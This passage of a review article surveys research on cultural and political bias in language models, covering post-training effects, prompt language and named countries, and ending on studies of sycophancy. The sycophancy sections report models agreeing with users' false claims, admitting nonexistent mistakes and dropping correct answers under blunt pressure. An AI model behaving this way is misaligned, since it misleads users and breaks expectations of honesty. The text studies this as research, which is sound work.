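The developer of the OLMo models also publishes intermediate versions, which make it possible to locate the change within post-training. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, entropy fell from 0.84 to 0.63 after supervised fine-tuning and then barely changed, ending at 0.64. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the later steps reversed about half of the drop. Most of the concentration therefore appears to come from the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning rather than from preference training.

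It is less clear what in those examples causes this concentration. Dolci is the set of example answers made for OLMo 3, whose 7-billion-parameter version also became more concentrated after fine-tuning. Yet Sahu and colleagues found that India was the most common place in Dolci's cultural requests. They did not label the replies, which may mention other countries. It is also possible that fine-tuning teaches a model to settle on one typical answer, which would magnify any small preferences it already had.

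A base model continues text and does not really choose a country, so the two versions do slightly different tasks. The researchers gave both the same wording to reduce this problem, but they tested only English.

### Governments before and after post-training

*It's the humans, not the data*, by Stuart Bladon and Brinnae Bent of Duke University, most directly challenges the idea that bias comes from pretraining. They compared the base and post-trained (chat) versions of seven models: Mistral from France, LLaMA 3 and Gemma 4 from the United States, and Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, Yi 1.5 and GLM 4 from China.

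Each model read short accounts of a dispute between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that entered its airspace, and the two countries disagree about whether the incursion was deliberate. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should pick China for the first question and the other country for the second, while one that tends to pick the country labelled A will give the same answer to both.

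Bladon and Bent wrote 79 such scenarios, varied which country was the aggressor, and averaged the results over both orders of naming the countries. Their main analysis uses the 31 scenarios in which the answer flipped between the two questions for at least 70% of the combinations of model and language. They scored each answer in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing China to the probability of choosing the other country, so zero means no preference.

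Qwen changed the most. Its base version scored −0.15, which means odds of 0.86 to 1, or roughly even. Its chat version scored +2.91, or about 18 to 1 in favour of China. The shift is 3.06, which multiplies the odds by about 21. (The abstract calls this an 18-fold shift, but 18 to 1 is where the chat version ended up.) The other Chinese models changed less:

| Model | Base version | Chat version | Odds for the chat version |
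|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | 18 to 1 for China |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | 1.2 to 1 for China |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | 1.1 to 1 against China |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | 2.1 to 1 against China |

All three Western models shifted against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. So six of the seven models, all but Yi, moved toward their maker's side. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided would happen by chance one time in eight. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives stronger evidence, but with only seven models, Qwen strongly affects the result. Most of the chat models also ended up near or below neutral on China, so Qwen is the only Chinese model that clearly favours China.

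Qwen's preference did not depend on facts about real countries. With invented names, it rated the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest and the English-sounding Bretherland lowest. The preference also persisted when the researchers told Qwen to be as neutral as possible, although the score on the first question fell from 3.09 to 1.37.

When the models explained themselves in a sentence or two before choosing, Qwen's preference score fell to +0.84, or about 2.3 to 1. Its final choices were almost evenly split because it tended to choose whichever country was labelled B. A user who asks Qwen about a border dispute is unlikely to see anything like an 18-to-1 preference.

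The experiment has other limits. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. Mistral's base version almost never answered with a letter, so its score is unreliable. GLM's base version behaved very differently from the others, possibly because it had already received some post-training.

The base models may also have preferences that a forced choice cannot detect. If so, post-training might reveal a preference rather than create one. Bladon and Bent acknowledge this and say they cannot tell whether any company intended the result. A developer could accidentally change how a model treats countries while training it to be helpful or cautious.

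### Written principles

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. The model criticises and revises its own replies according to the principles, and training then makes replies like the revised ones more likely. The constitution makes some of the intended values public, but someone still has to choose the principles.

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, took the 55 of 353 World Values Survey questions on which countries disagree most and asked Claude Sonnet 4 each one five times. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with the averages for Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), and least with those for Libya (0.28) and Pakistan (0.29). The United States ranked 14th, at 0.77, though the margins of error for the United States and Germany overlap.

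Claude's answers were reportedly outside the range of the 90 countries' averages on 31 of the 47 questions with enough valid replies. For example, when asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude answered 10 out of 10 every time, while the highest national average was 9.02.

This result is much less remarkable than it sounds, because a country can average 10 only if every respondent answers 10. Any Dane or Swede who chose 10 was also outside the range of all 90 countries. Comparing one respondent with national averages will make almost anyone with firm opinions look extreme. The result shows that Claude gives firm, liberal answers to divisive questions, but not that nobody shares its views.

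Pourdavood suggests that the constitution pushes answers to the ends of the scale. A principle such as choosing the least discriminatory response has no natural stopping point, so a model that applies it consistently may arrive at the most tolerant answer available. This is plausible, but the study did not compare Claude with a version trained without the constitution. Removing the system prompt raised Claude's refusals from 15% to 44% of replies but hardly changed the answers it did give. So Claude probably acquired these values in training, but they could have come from pretraining, raters or the constitution. Claude Opus 4.7, a later model from the same company, tended to choose the midpoint on the Ghent team's European questions, so constitutional training does not always lead to extreme answers.

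The study also turned the questions into requests for advice and added a sentence saying which of 12 countries the user was writing from. In three-quarters of the comparisons with survey data, the position implied by the advice did not change. When it changed, it moved toward the named country's survey values 60% of the time. A Claude model scored the advice, and a human coder who checked 40 replies largely agreed with it.

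Different authors might write different principles. Anthropic researchers trained a model with a constitution based on the views of about 1,000 members of the public, and found less measured bias in it. Everyone consulted was American, so the experiment provides little evidence of what authors in Lagos or Jakarta would change.

### Retraining a model toward other people

If post-training can create a default, it should also be able to change one. Czolgowski and Iyasele tried this with a small amount of extra training. They gave three models profiles, such as a 30-to-49-year-old American man with a medium level of education, and asked how important God is in life on a scale from 1 to 10. They then compared the answers with those of real people who fit each of 63 profiles from China, Slovakia and the United States.

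The models did not do best on people from their own country. Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model, did worse on Chinese people than any model did on any other country's population. Bielik, a Polish model, often avoided extreme answers. For the American man, it chose 5 about 90% of the time, while 37% of the real respondents chose 10.

For each of two models, the researchers then took the five profiles it represented worst and trained it on how such people had answered other survey questions. The training left the model's original parameters unchanged and adjusted only a small set of added ones, using fewer than 1,200 examples and under 15 minutes of computing. Bielik's error fell by 16.8%, and all five of its target profiles improved.

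But the five profiles Bielik got most wrong were Americans before the training and elderly Chinese people afterwards. A likely reason is that the real averages are far apart, at 6.7 for Americans and 2.8 for Chinese people, so training that makes the model's answers more religious in general would make them more accurate for Americans and less accurate for Chinese people. With only one test question, it is hard to know whether Bielik learned anything about American culture beyond giving more religious answers.

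Another approach is to keep all the training data and label it. Sahu and colleagues fine-tuned a small base model on data tagged by language, place and type of cultural content. Its accuracy on a test of social norms in different countries was 8 percentage points higher than with the same training without tags, though its score on everyday cultural knowledge was 1 point lower. Training a finished model further on only the cultural examples raised its social norms score by just 0.2 points and lowered its mathematics score by 5 points. What a model learns about cultures may therefore depend on whether its training distinguishes between them, as well as on how many cultural examples it includes.

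### The data or the post-training

The evidence that post-training has an effect is strongest where researchers have compared two versions of the same model, as they have for Qwen's preference for China and for the concentration on Japan and the United States. Rozado's political tests fit the same pattern. Czolgowski and Iyasele summarize his results as showing that base models were fairly neutral and that the left lean appeared after fine-tuning.

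However, the base models in the Duke study were less neutral than its title implies. Excluding GLM, all six scored between −0.73 and −0.15 on China, which means they leaned slightly against it, the furthest by about 2 to 1. Post-training strengthened the lean against China in the three Western models and Yi. Only Qwen's and Baichuan's scores changed sign, and Baichuan's final score was too close to zero to count as a preference. The base models that Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tested also mentioned the United States often. In many cases, pretraining seems to create a weak preference that post-training makes much stronger.

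Post-training also consists largely of data, so it is misleading to attribute the default to "the humans, not the data." Much of that data now comes from other models, which also learned from the web.

Nobody has run an equally good comparison for cultural values. Kan and colleagues attribute the contrast between autonomy in Western models and harmony in Chinese ones to both stages, but comparing the two groups cannot separate the stages' effects because the groups differ in both. Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese models answer moral questionnaires more like Americans. Chinese companies choose their own examples and raters, so the tilt their models share with American ones suggests a common source, which could be English web text or example answers written by American models.

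OLMo could help show which stage of training produces the tilt toward American values, because its developer publishes the training data and the model versions from each stage. If the base version's answers are already closer to Americans' answers than to Jordanians', the tilt comes at least partly from pretraining. If the tilt appears only after supervised fine-tuning, it probably came from the example answers used in that stage, and researchers could search those for the advice that caused it.

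## How the prompt's language and a stated country change the answer

The language a user writes in and any country or culture they name can give a model clues about where they come from before any disagreement begins, and both change the answer. Switching the language alone does little to bring the answer closer to the views of its speakers. Naming a country does more, mainly on subjects such as religion where the differences between countries are well known, but it can also produce a caricature.

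### Why fluency does not bring shared values

A model can learn Danish from any Danish text, including translated American novels and software manuals. What it learned about marriage or religion from English text can carry over into its Danish answers. The language of a prompt also often doesn't identify a country.

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models that are better at a language also come closer to its speakers' values. They asked three Google Gemma models and three OpenAI models to imagine surveying random people on a topic and write out the replies. The prompts were in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese and named no country. The researchers then compared the share in favour among the imagined replies with the share in real surveys.

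Among the Gemma models, those with better language skills matched the speakers' values more closely in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was true only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched less closely. The best matches had a correlation of only about 0.4.

When prompted in Dutch, five of the six models gave answers closer to those of Americans than to those of the Dutch. In Danish, three of the six were closer to Americans than to Danes, and in Portuguese none showed an American tilt. Most speakers of Dutch and Danish live in one country, so uncertainty about which country is meant probably doesn't explain the tilt in those languages. But people in these countries gave very similar survey answers, so a little noise could make a model look American rather than Dutch.

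The models' answers contained a lot of random variation. Consistency in answering the same question was a better predictor of a model's match with human values than language skill was. This is partly a statistical effect, because answers that change at random can't correlate strongly with anything.

### Where models place the middle in 16 languages

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) let models write freely instead of answering a survey. They tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, including immigration, democracy and public transport. For each combination of model, language and topic, they collected ten passages arguing for a position, ten arguing against it and ten responding to a neutral request, about 74,000 passages in total. On climate change, for example, one prompt asked for a news article "supporting environmental policies", while others replaced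 "supporting" with "opposing" or "regarding".

To find each cell's neutral point, the researchers first used software to turn every passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then trained a simple statistical model on the numbers from that cell's 20 argued passages to distinguish the case for from the case against. The model scored the ten neutral passages from −1 (like the case against) to +1 (like the case for), and the average score was the neutral point.

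This method doesn't require anyone to define a neutral article on immigration, because each model's own output sets both ends of its scale. But the scale can also change with the language. If a model argues more fiercely against immigration in Thai than in English, its neutral Thai passages may look more favourable to immigration even if they make the same points as the English ones.

Most of the variation in the scores, 88%, was between passages in the same cell. The other 12% was systematic, and Amayuelas and colleagues divided it among the three factors:

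| Source | Share of systematic variation | Share of all variation |
|---|---|---|
| Language, including its combination with topic | 62% | about 7.5% |
| Topic alone | 26% | about 3% |
| Anything involving the model | 12% | about 1.5% |

So the language mattered about five times as much as the choice of model, but both mattered far less than whatever differed within a cell. The researchers attribute the 88% to the wording of each prompt, since it hardly changed when they removed the randomness from the models' choice of words. But the ten prompts in a cell also asked for different genres and aspects of the topic, such as a report on the economics of climate change or an editorial on technology. They estimate that the prompts explain at most 45% of the variation within cells. Some of the rest is probably measurement error, because the scores for single passages agreed only moderately with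 human ratings. Either way, one article is poor evidence of a model's neutral point.

### Why a language has no single lean

The effect of the prompt's language depended mostly on the topic. Shifts specific to a language and topic explained 6.4% of all the variation, while shifts that a language produced uniformly across topics explained only about 1%. A developer who made one adjustment per language would therefore miss most of the effect. Two languages whose answers are far apart on democracy can be close on another topic or even swap places. Language mattered most for democracy and gender, and least for renewable energy.

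This is weaker evidence against a consistent political lean than it seems, because which political side the case for something falls on depends on the issue. A language that made models more conservative could lead them to favor the case for military operations and the case against gender policies. The calculation would count those as separate shifts rather than one lean. The researchers also checked whether the pattern across languages matched known cultural differences, and found no closer match than would be expected by chance.

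The pattern was similar across models from nine companies. The average of ten models predicted the eleventh's results with a correlation of 0.61. This agreement could come from similar training text, but every model also received the same translated phrases, so an odd word choice in Swahili would affect all of them. Switching between near-synonyms such as "about" and "regarding" moved the neutral point by 0.16, compared with 0.28 for switching languages and 0.09 for switching models. A second translation might shrink the language effect considerably, though it probably wouldn't eliminate it.

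### Stronger arguments for one side

Amayuelas and colleagues also used their argued passages to test for even-handedness, with a method based on Anthropic's. Gemini 3 Flash compared 12,318 pairs of passages, one for and one against, and judged whether the tested model had helped both sides equally. It rated 14.5% of the pairs uneven. The share was between 25% and 40% for gender, immigration and climate change, which were the three worst topics for all 11 models, and below 18% for each of the other 11 topics.

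When one argument in a pair was stronger, it was the argument in favor 11.5 times as often as the argument against. On the three topics with the worst imbalance, the stronger arguments tended to support gender policies, migration and environmental policies, which fits the left lean in other political tests. But the 11.5 figure covers every topic, so it may partly reflect a general tendency to argue more readily for a position than against it. Models also hedged more when asked to argue against a position, and refused almost three times as often as when asked to argue for one, though most of the refusals came from three models.

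The share of pairs rated even-handed depends heavily on the judge, ranging from 86% to 97% across three judge models. But the three agreed on which topics were worst and which side did better. No human graded the pairs.

### Survey answers in the local language

A shifting neutral point doesn't show whether a model's answers in Thai come closer to what Thai people think. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) tested this more directly with ten models, 11 languages and 63 questions. The World Values Survey supplied 39 of the questions, and the other 24 came from a questionnaire by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores countries on six dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. The researchers paired each language with one country.

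The researchers used four kinds of prompt. The first simply asked the question in the local language. They dropped it from the main analysis because models switched between answering as people and as machines. When asked how important leisure is, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes chose "not at all important", with the explanation that an AI needs no leisure time. The second prompt, also in the local language, told the model to answer as a human. The third, in the local language too, told it to answer as a person from the country, and the fourth gave that same instruction in English.

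The table gives the correlation between the models' answers and those of people in the country the prompt was meant for, across 23 World Values Survey questions.

| Country | Local language only | Local language and country | English and country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| United States | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Germany | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Japan | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
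| China | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Brazil | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Iran | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Turkey | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Egypt | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| India | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Russia | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The models matched the first four countries well whatever the prompt. When they answered in Arabic with no country named, their answers correlated at 0.69 with Germans' answers and only 0.26 with Egyptians'. On average, using a country's language raised the match with that country by 0.08 compared with prompts meant for other countries, but Russian lowered the match with Russians by 0.10.

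The prompt's language affected the answers about as much as naming a country did. But most of these changes had little relation to how people's views differ between countries. On homosexuality, for example, average human answers vary greatly between countries, while the models gave tolerant answers in nearly every language.

Some of the changes may come from differences in how the questions are worded in each language. *LLMs and Cultural Values* points out that the English survey asks about "having casual sex", while the German version specifies frequently changing partners and the Arabic version refers to sex outside marriage. A model may therefore answer these questions differently even if the values it expresses are the same in all three languages.

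Vicario and colleagues used the official survey wording in far more languages, though with only one model, GPT-4o-mini. They asked how justifiable 13 actions are, and found that the effect of language depended on the action. The model condemned cheating on taxes and taking bribes almost equally strongly in every language. On homosexuality, abortion and divorce, its answers varied less across languages than people's do across countries, and clustered around the levels typical of WEIRD countries. (One passage of the paper calls these answers stricter than local opinion outside those countries, which contradicts its finding that WEIRD publics are more accepting.) On political violence, the model's answers varied more across languages than people's do across countries.

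### What naming a country adds

In the test by Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, naming the country in the prompt raised the match by 0.16, twice as much as using the local language alone. Prompts that named the country worked about as well overall in the local language as in English. English did better on another measure, the correlation across countries between the models' answers to a question and people's answers. For the World Values Survey questions, that correlation was 0.23 with the local language alone, 0.38 with the country named in the local language, and 0.44 with the country named in English. For Hofstede's dimensions, the figures were 0.10, 0.28 and 0.53. Using the local language as well seems to have added variation that obscured the effect of naming the country.

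Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, found much the same for China. They gave Hofstede's questionnaire to four OpenAI models and two DeepSeek models. Asking in Chinese instead of English reduced the models' total distance from Chinese survey scores by 15%. Naming China in an English prompt reduced it by 30%, and naming it in a Chinese prompt reduced it by about 22%. Both DeepSeek models, though Chinese, stayed closer to American scores than to Chinese ones under every prompt.

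Their second study, *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), tested eight models in English only, on six countries. Naming the country brought seven of the models closer to the target countries overall, but Llama 3.1 moved away from five of the six, and its total distance from the targets rose by 27%.

The exact percentages in both studies are doubtful. Hofstede's formulas require researchers to choose a constant for each dimension, and Rigouts Terryn and Bulté argue that absolute scores therefore cannot be compared between models and people. Luther and Brown chose constants that centred their own results. With English prompts and no country named, DeepSeek-V3 was 68.5 points from the United States in one of their studies and 97.1 in the other. The ranking of the prompts is more believable, because naming a country also worked better than changing the language in tests with other measures.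 In Tao and colleagues' earlier test, naming the country helped for most countries too.

### Three ways to mention a country

A user can name a country by saying they are from there, telling the model to answer as if it were from there, or asking how someone from there would answer. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker et al., 2026) compares all three on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, using seven languages and 13 countries. It measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the model's answer and the distribution of people's answers. The table shows how much each prompt narrowed that gap compared with asking in English and naming no country. Negative numbers mean the gap widened.

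| Prompt, in the local language | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | −0.005 | −0.010 | +0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from" the country | +0.007 | +0.018 | +0.038 | −0.007 |
| Answer as if from the country | +0.031 | +0.019 | +0.059 | +0.020 |
| Predict how someone from there would answer | +0.073 | +0.019 | +0.075 | +0.034 |

Changing the prompt's language alone didn't help GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 either, though both are newer than any model that Luther and Brown or Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested. It noticeably changed all four models' answers, but moved three models' slightly further from those of the language's speakers. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three ways of mentioning the country worked about equally well. Gemini's best score comes with a caveat, because it gave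 a usable answer to only 79% of those questions.

The gains look small. Asking GPT-5.4 for a prediction reduced the gap by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27. But the gap could never reach zero on a question that divides people, because the researchers compared a single answer from the model with the answers of a whole population.

It is also unclear how much the second row should change. Someone who says "I am from India" hasn't asked for an Indian answer, and may want the answer the model would give anyone. In the audit of personal advice described earlier, stating a country in this way changed the advice more than writing the prompt in the local language did.

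Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three small models built for particular languages. When asked to predict local answers, none did better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini. Jais, an Arabic model, moved away from the answers of people in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, while all four general models moved closer. Models this small may be worse at prediction, but training for a particular language didn't make up for their size.

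### Where country labels produce stereotypes

Country labels work best when a crude idea of the country is roughly right. In Wedgwood and colleagues' test, gains were largest on religion and in countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India, whose people differ from the models' default in several familiar ways. Gains were smallest for Britain, Canada and the United States. Qwen's predictions for those three countries were worse than its default answers because the label changed many answers that needed little or no change.

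Questions about trust in institutions were much harder. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how far Indians' trust exceeds the world average, and missed the unusually high trust that people in China report. It also predicted that Argentines and Colombians are more optimistic about science than the world average, but they are less optimistic. A general impression of a country as religious or traditional helps little with such questions.

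Telling a model to answer as someone from a particular country can move its answers further from that country's, even when the country is rich and Western. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, telling models to answer as French people increased their total distance from France by 14% and brought them closer to the United States. All eight models ended up nearer to Americans than to the French. One possible reason is that the models gave democracies low scores for acceptance of hierarchy, while France scores fairly high on that dimension in Hofstede's data. The models may have answered as generic Westerners.

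Something similar may happen with non-Western countries. In Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's test, when English prompts asked models to answer as an Indian person, their answers had a correlation of only 0.20 with Indians' answers, but 0.72 with Americans'. When models were asked to answer as an Arab person, the correlation with Indians' answers was much higher, at 0.57. The Arab label seems to have made the models' answers more traditional in general, which happened to bring them closer to Indians' answers.

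Some of the written replies were cruder. When Gemini was asked to describe an ideal job as a Dutch person, it chose organising bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama, answering as a Russian, began several replies with "Comrade". Stereotyping is easy to recognise in replies like these but not in an exaggerated number on a survey scale, which can even improve a model's score if it happens to fall near the national average.

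Matching a country's average more closely can make an answer worse for a particular user. An Egyptian who isn't religious might agree with a model's default answer about religion, then mention Egypt and get an answer further from their own view.

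## Why models yield to a user or hold their position

How a model responds to disagreement depends on its training and on how the user presents the objection. Preference training can reward agreement, although human raters favour it only slightly. In experiments, a blunt correction changed models' answers more often than a reasoned argument did. On moral questions, most models moved a larger share of the way towards a view close to their own than towards a distant one.

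### How preference training rewards agreement

In 2022, Perez and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to models trained on human feedback, after an introduction stating the user's view on a subject such as politics or philosophy. The models tended to choose the answer that matched the user's view. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) describe such tests as proofs of concept and report the same tendency in five released assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

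To investigate why models yield to users, researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the reply they preferred. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies.

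Training can magnify a small bias like this. Developers often train a separate reward model to predict the raters' choices, then train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed an idealised version, in which training changes the probability of each reply as follows:

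new P(reply) = old P(reply) × e^(β × score) ÷ Z

Here β is the strength of the training, and Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and every agreeing reply scores one point higher than every correction. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7, so the model then agrees 40% of the time. With β = 2, it agrees 65% of the time. If corrections scored one point higher instead, training with β = 1 would cut agreement to 8%. A model that agreed 0.1% of the time before training with β = 1 would still agree less than 0.3% of the time afterwards, even if agreement scored one point higher.

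The direction of the change therefore depends on which kind of reply scores higher. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When they sampled several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

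This fits the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues found with the reward model for Claude 2. Selecting more strongly for high scores increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or the example answers probably contributed too.

Raters with this bias reward agreement with whatever the user believes, so a model can learn to agree with users on both sides of a debate. Preference training could therefore give a model a Western default for users who express no view and also make it drop that default as soon as a user objects.

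### Raters, grading instructions and user profiles

More recent evidence suggests that human raters are only part of the explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, measured how much more often raters chose the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. In the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

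When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, raters favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but slightly preferred the less agreeable one, by 2.3 points, in Community Alignment. This shows that a developer's choice of preference data can matter a great deal. It doesn't show that people in some countries like agreement more, because the datasets differ in their questions and instructions as well as their raters.

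Automated graders can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained versions of a small Llama model to favour each of 20 values, and other versions to favour the opposite of each value, using such instructions. The versions trained to favour the values failed to challenge claims that needed correcting 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to favour the opposites. The difference is small, and the researchers had picked values that were likely to produce one. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effects went in both directions.

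A description of the user had a larger effect. Across 14 models, putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The profiles and messages were artificial, but many assistants now store information about their users, which could make them more agreeable even before the user objects.

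Without any profile, the models also agreed inappropriately more often with users who seemed closed to disagreement (34.2% of messages) than with users who seemed open to it (14.0%).

### How long models hold out

Many users object more than once. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON Bench, a test in which the user keeps up the pressure over five turns, and applied it to 17 models. Its two measures are turn of flip, the average number of turns before a model first departs from the expected position, and number of flips, how often the model changes sides.

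A model that holds its position for two turns, gives in on the third, recovers on the fourth and gives in again on the fifth has flipped three times. One that gives in on the third turn and never recovers has flipped only once, although it also held for two turns before giving in.

In 100 of the 500 conversations, the researchers told the model to defend one side of a debate, and the user simply repeated "I do not agree with your argument". In 200 others, the user's question assumed a stereotype, and the user then cited personal experience, other people's experience, a news report or study, and finally human nature. The remaining 200 started from a false factual assumption.

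Larger models generally held out longer. In the debates, the post-trained version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters held for an average of 0.83 turns and flipped 2.63 times, while the 72-billion-parameter version held for 4.90 turns and flipped 0.02 times. But a model that keeps to its assigned side of a debate may just be good at following instructions. On the stereotypes, where the models had no assigned side, the same two versions held for only 0.72 and 1.32 turns. Earlier work, including by Perez and colleagues, tended to find more sycophancy in larger models, so size alone doesn't reliably predict whether a model will hold its position.

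Hong and colleagues also conclude that post-training makes sycophancy worse, but their evidence is mixed. In the debates, five of the six base models kept their position after one objection more often than their post-trained versions did. The base version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did so 94% of the time, and the post-trained version 45%. However, the base models tended to repeat the same output from the second turn onwards, which can look like firmness. On the stereotypes, the base version held its position longer in every pair except Gemma's. On the false assumptions, there was no clear trend, though the post-trained version held longer in four of the six pairs.

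When the researchers later asked directly about false assumptions that a model had not corrected, the models correctly called between 51% and 75% of them false, so lack of knowledge does not explain most of these failures. A small change to the prompt could also make a model hold its position much longer. The smallest Qwen model held its side of the debate for 4.02 turns instead of 0.83 when the researchers had it reason as a third person called Andrew.

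### The same claim as a rebuttal and side by side

A model may also yield because of where a claim appears in the conversation. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested this with eight models, using multiple-choice questions that another model had answered differently. The tested model received the other model's full reasoning either as a reply to its own answer or alongside that answer, in which case it had to pick the more accurate of the two.

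Seven of the eight models adopted the other answer more often when it came as a rebuttal than when they judged the two answers side by side, on average 56.1% of the time compared with 43.6%. The difference was largest for Llama 3.3, at 86.0% against 56.5%. For DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini, it was small enough to be due to chance. The eighth model, GPT-4o mini, adopted the other answer less often when it came as a rebuttal.

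The phrasing of the rebuttal made an even larger difference. The models switched answers 84.5% of the time when the user wrote "The answer should be C", and 24.1% of the time when a neutrally worded message asked them to assess the answer C. Neither message gave a reason. Some of this may not be sycophancy, because a model could reasonably take the blunt version as a correction from someone who has the answer key. Still, the blunt version made models abandon 75.7% of their correct answers.

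It also made the models abandon 92.9% of their wrong answers, 17.2 points more than for their right answers, so they kept some ability to tell right from wrong answers. The gap grew to 24.6 points when the models compared the answers side by side. Kim and Khashabi therefore suggest that a user who wants to correct a model should start a new conversation and ask it to evaluate both answers. This might also help with a disagreement about family or religion, though Kim and Khashabi only used questions with a single right answer.

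### Near and distant moral views

Moral dilemmas usually have no answer key, but researchers can measure how far a model's view moves. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Baihui Wang and Bernard Koch gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, each with a scale from 1 (strongly prefer one option) to 7 (strongly prefer the other). They recorded the probability of all seven answers, so they could detect small shifts even when the most likely answer stayed the same. Then they reminded the model of its answer and gave it a persuasive argument for another position on the scale.

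Six of the models closed 30% to 50% of the gap to an opposing view one or two steps away, but only 7% to 24% of the gap to one at least four steps away. One dilemma asks whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent significant harm to others. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.5 starts at 5, leaning towards acceptable, and moves by its average amounts, which were 46% for near views and 12% for distant ones:

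- An argument for 3 is two steps away. It moves the average answer by 0.46 × 2 = 0.92, to about 4.1.
- An argument for 1 is four steps away. It moves the average answer by 0.12 × 4 = 0.48, to about 4.5.

The more modest argument has the larger effect here, but not for every model. GPT-5.4 mini closed 43% of the near gaps and 24% of the distant ones, so the modest argument would move it by 0.86 and the more distant one by 0.96. Two models did not follow the pattern of closing a larger share of the near gaps. DeepSeek-V3.2 closed only 4% of the near gaps and 28% of the distant ones, and Qwen 2.5 closed about the same share of both.

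Distance is also hard to separate from how firm the model's first answer was. If a model starts at 7, no opposing view is only one or two steps away, so the nearby opposing views mostly come from dilemmas on which the model had only a mild preference. Wang and Koch adjusted for how extreme and how confident the first answers were. The probability of adopting the exact position in the argument still fell with distance in seven of the eight models, but the effect was statistically clear in only five.

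Wang and Koch also estimated the distance at which each model's willingness to adopt the exact position changes sharply. This threshold was 2.3 steps for Phi-4, 3.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 4.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.5 for GPT-5.4. The other three models had no reliable threshold. Wang and Koch conclude that newer models accommodate a wider range of views but resist more abruptly outside that range. The margins of error overlap, though. GPT-4o's threshold could be anywhere from 2.2 to 4.4, and Sonnet's from 3.4 to 4.4. Even beyond the threshold, the models' average answers drifted towards the argument.

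The pattern did not carry over to factual questions. Wang and Koch tested four models on 17 factual questions, and distance had no significant effect for three of the models. Qwen 3.7 Max did not move at all. Wang and Koch take this as a sign that models update differently on moral questions. But 17 questions is a small sample, and a factual question with two possible answers has no sensible middle position for a model to move to.

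### Whose view it is and who else shares it

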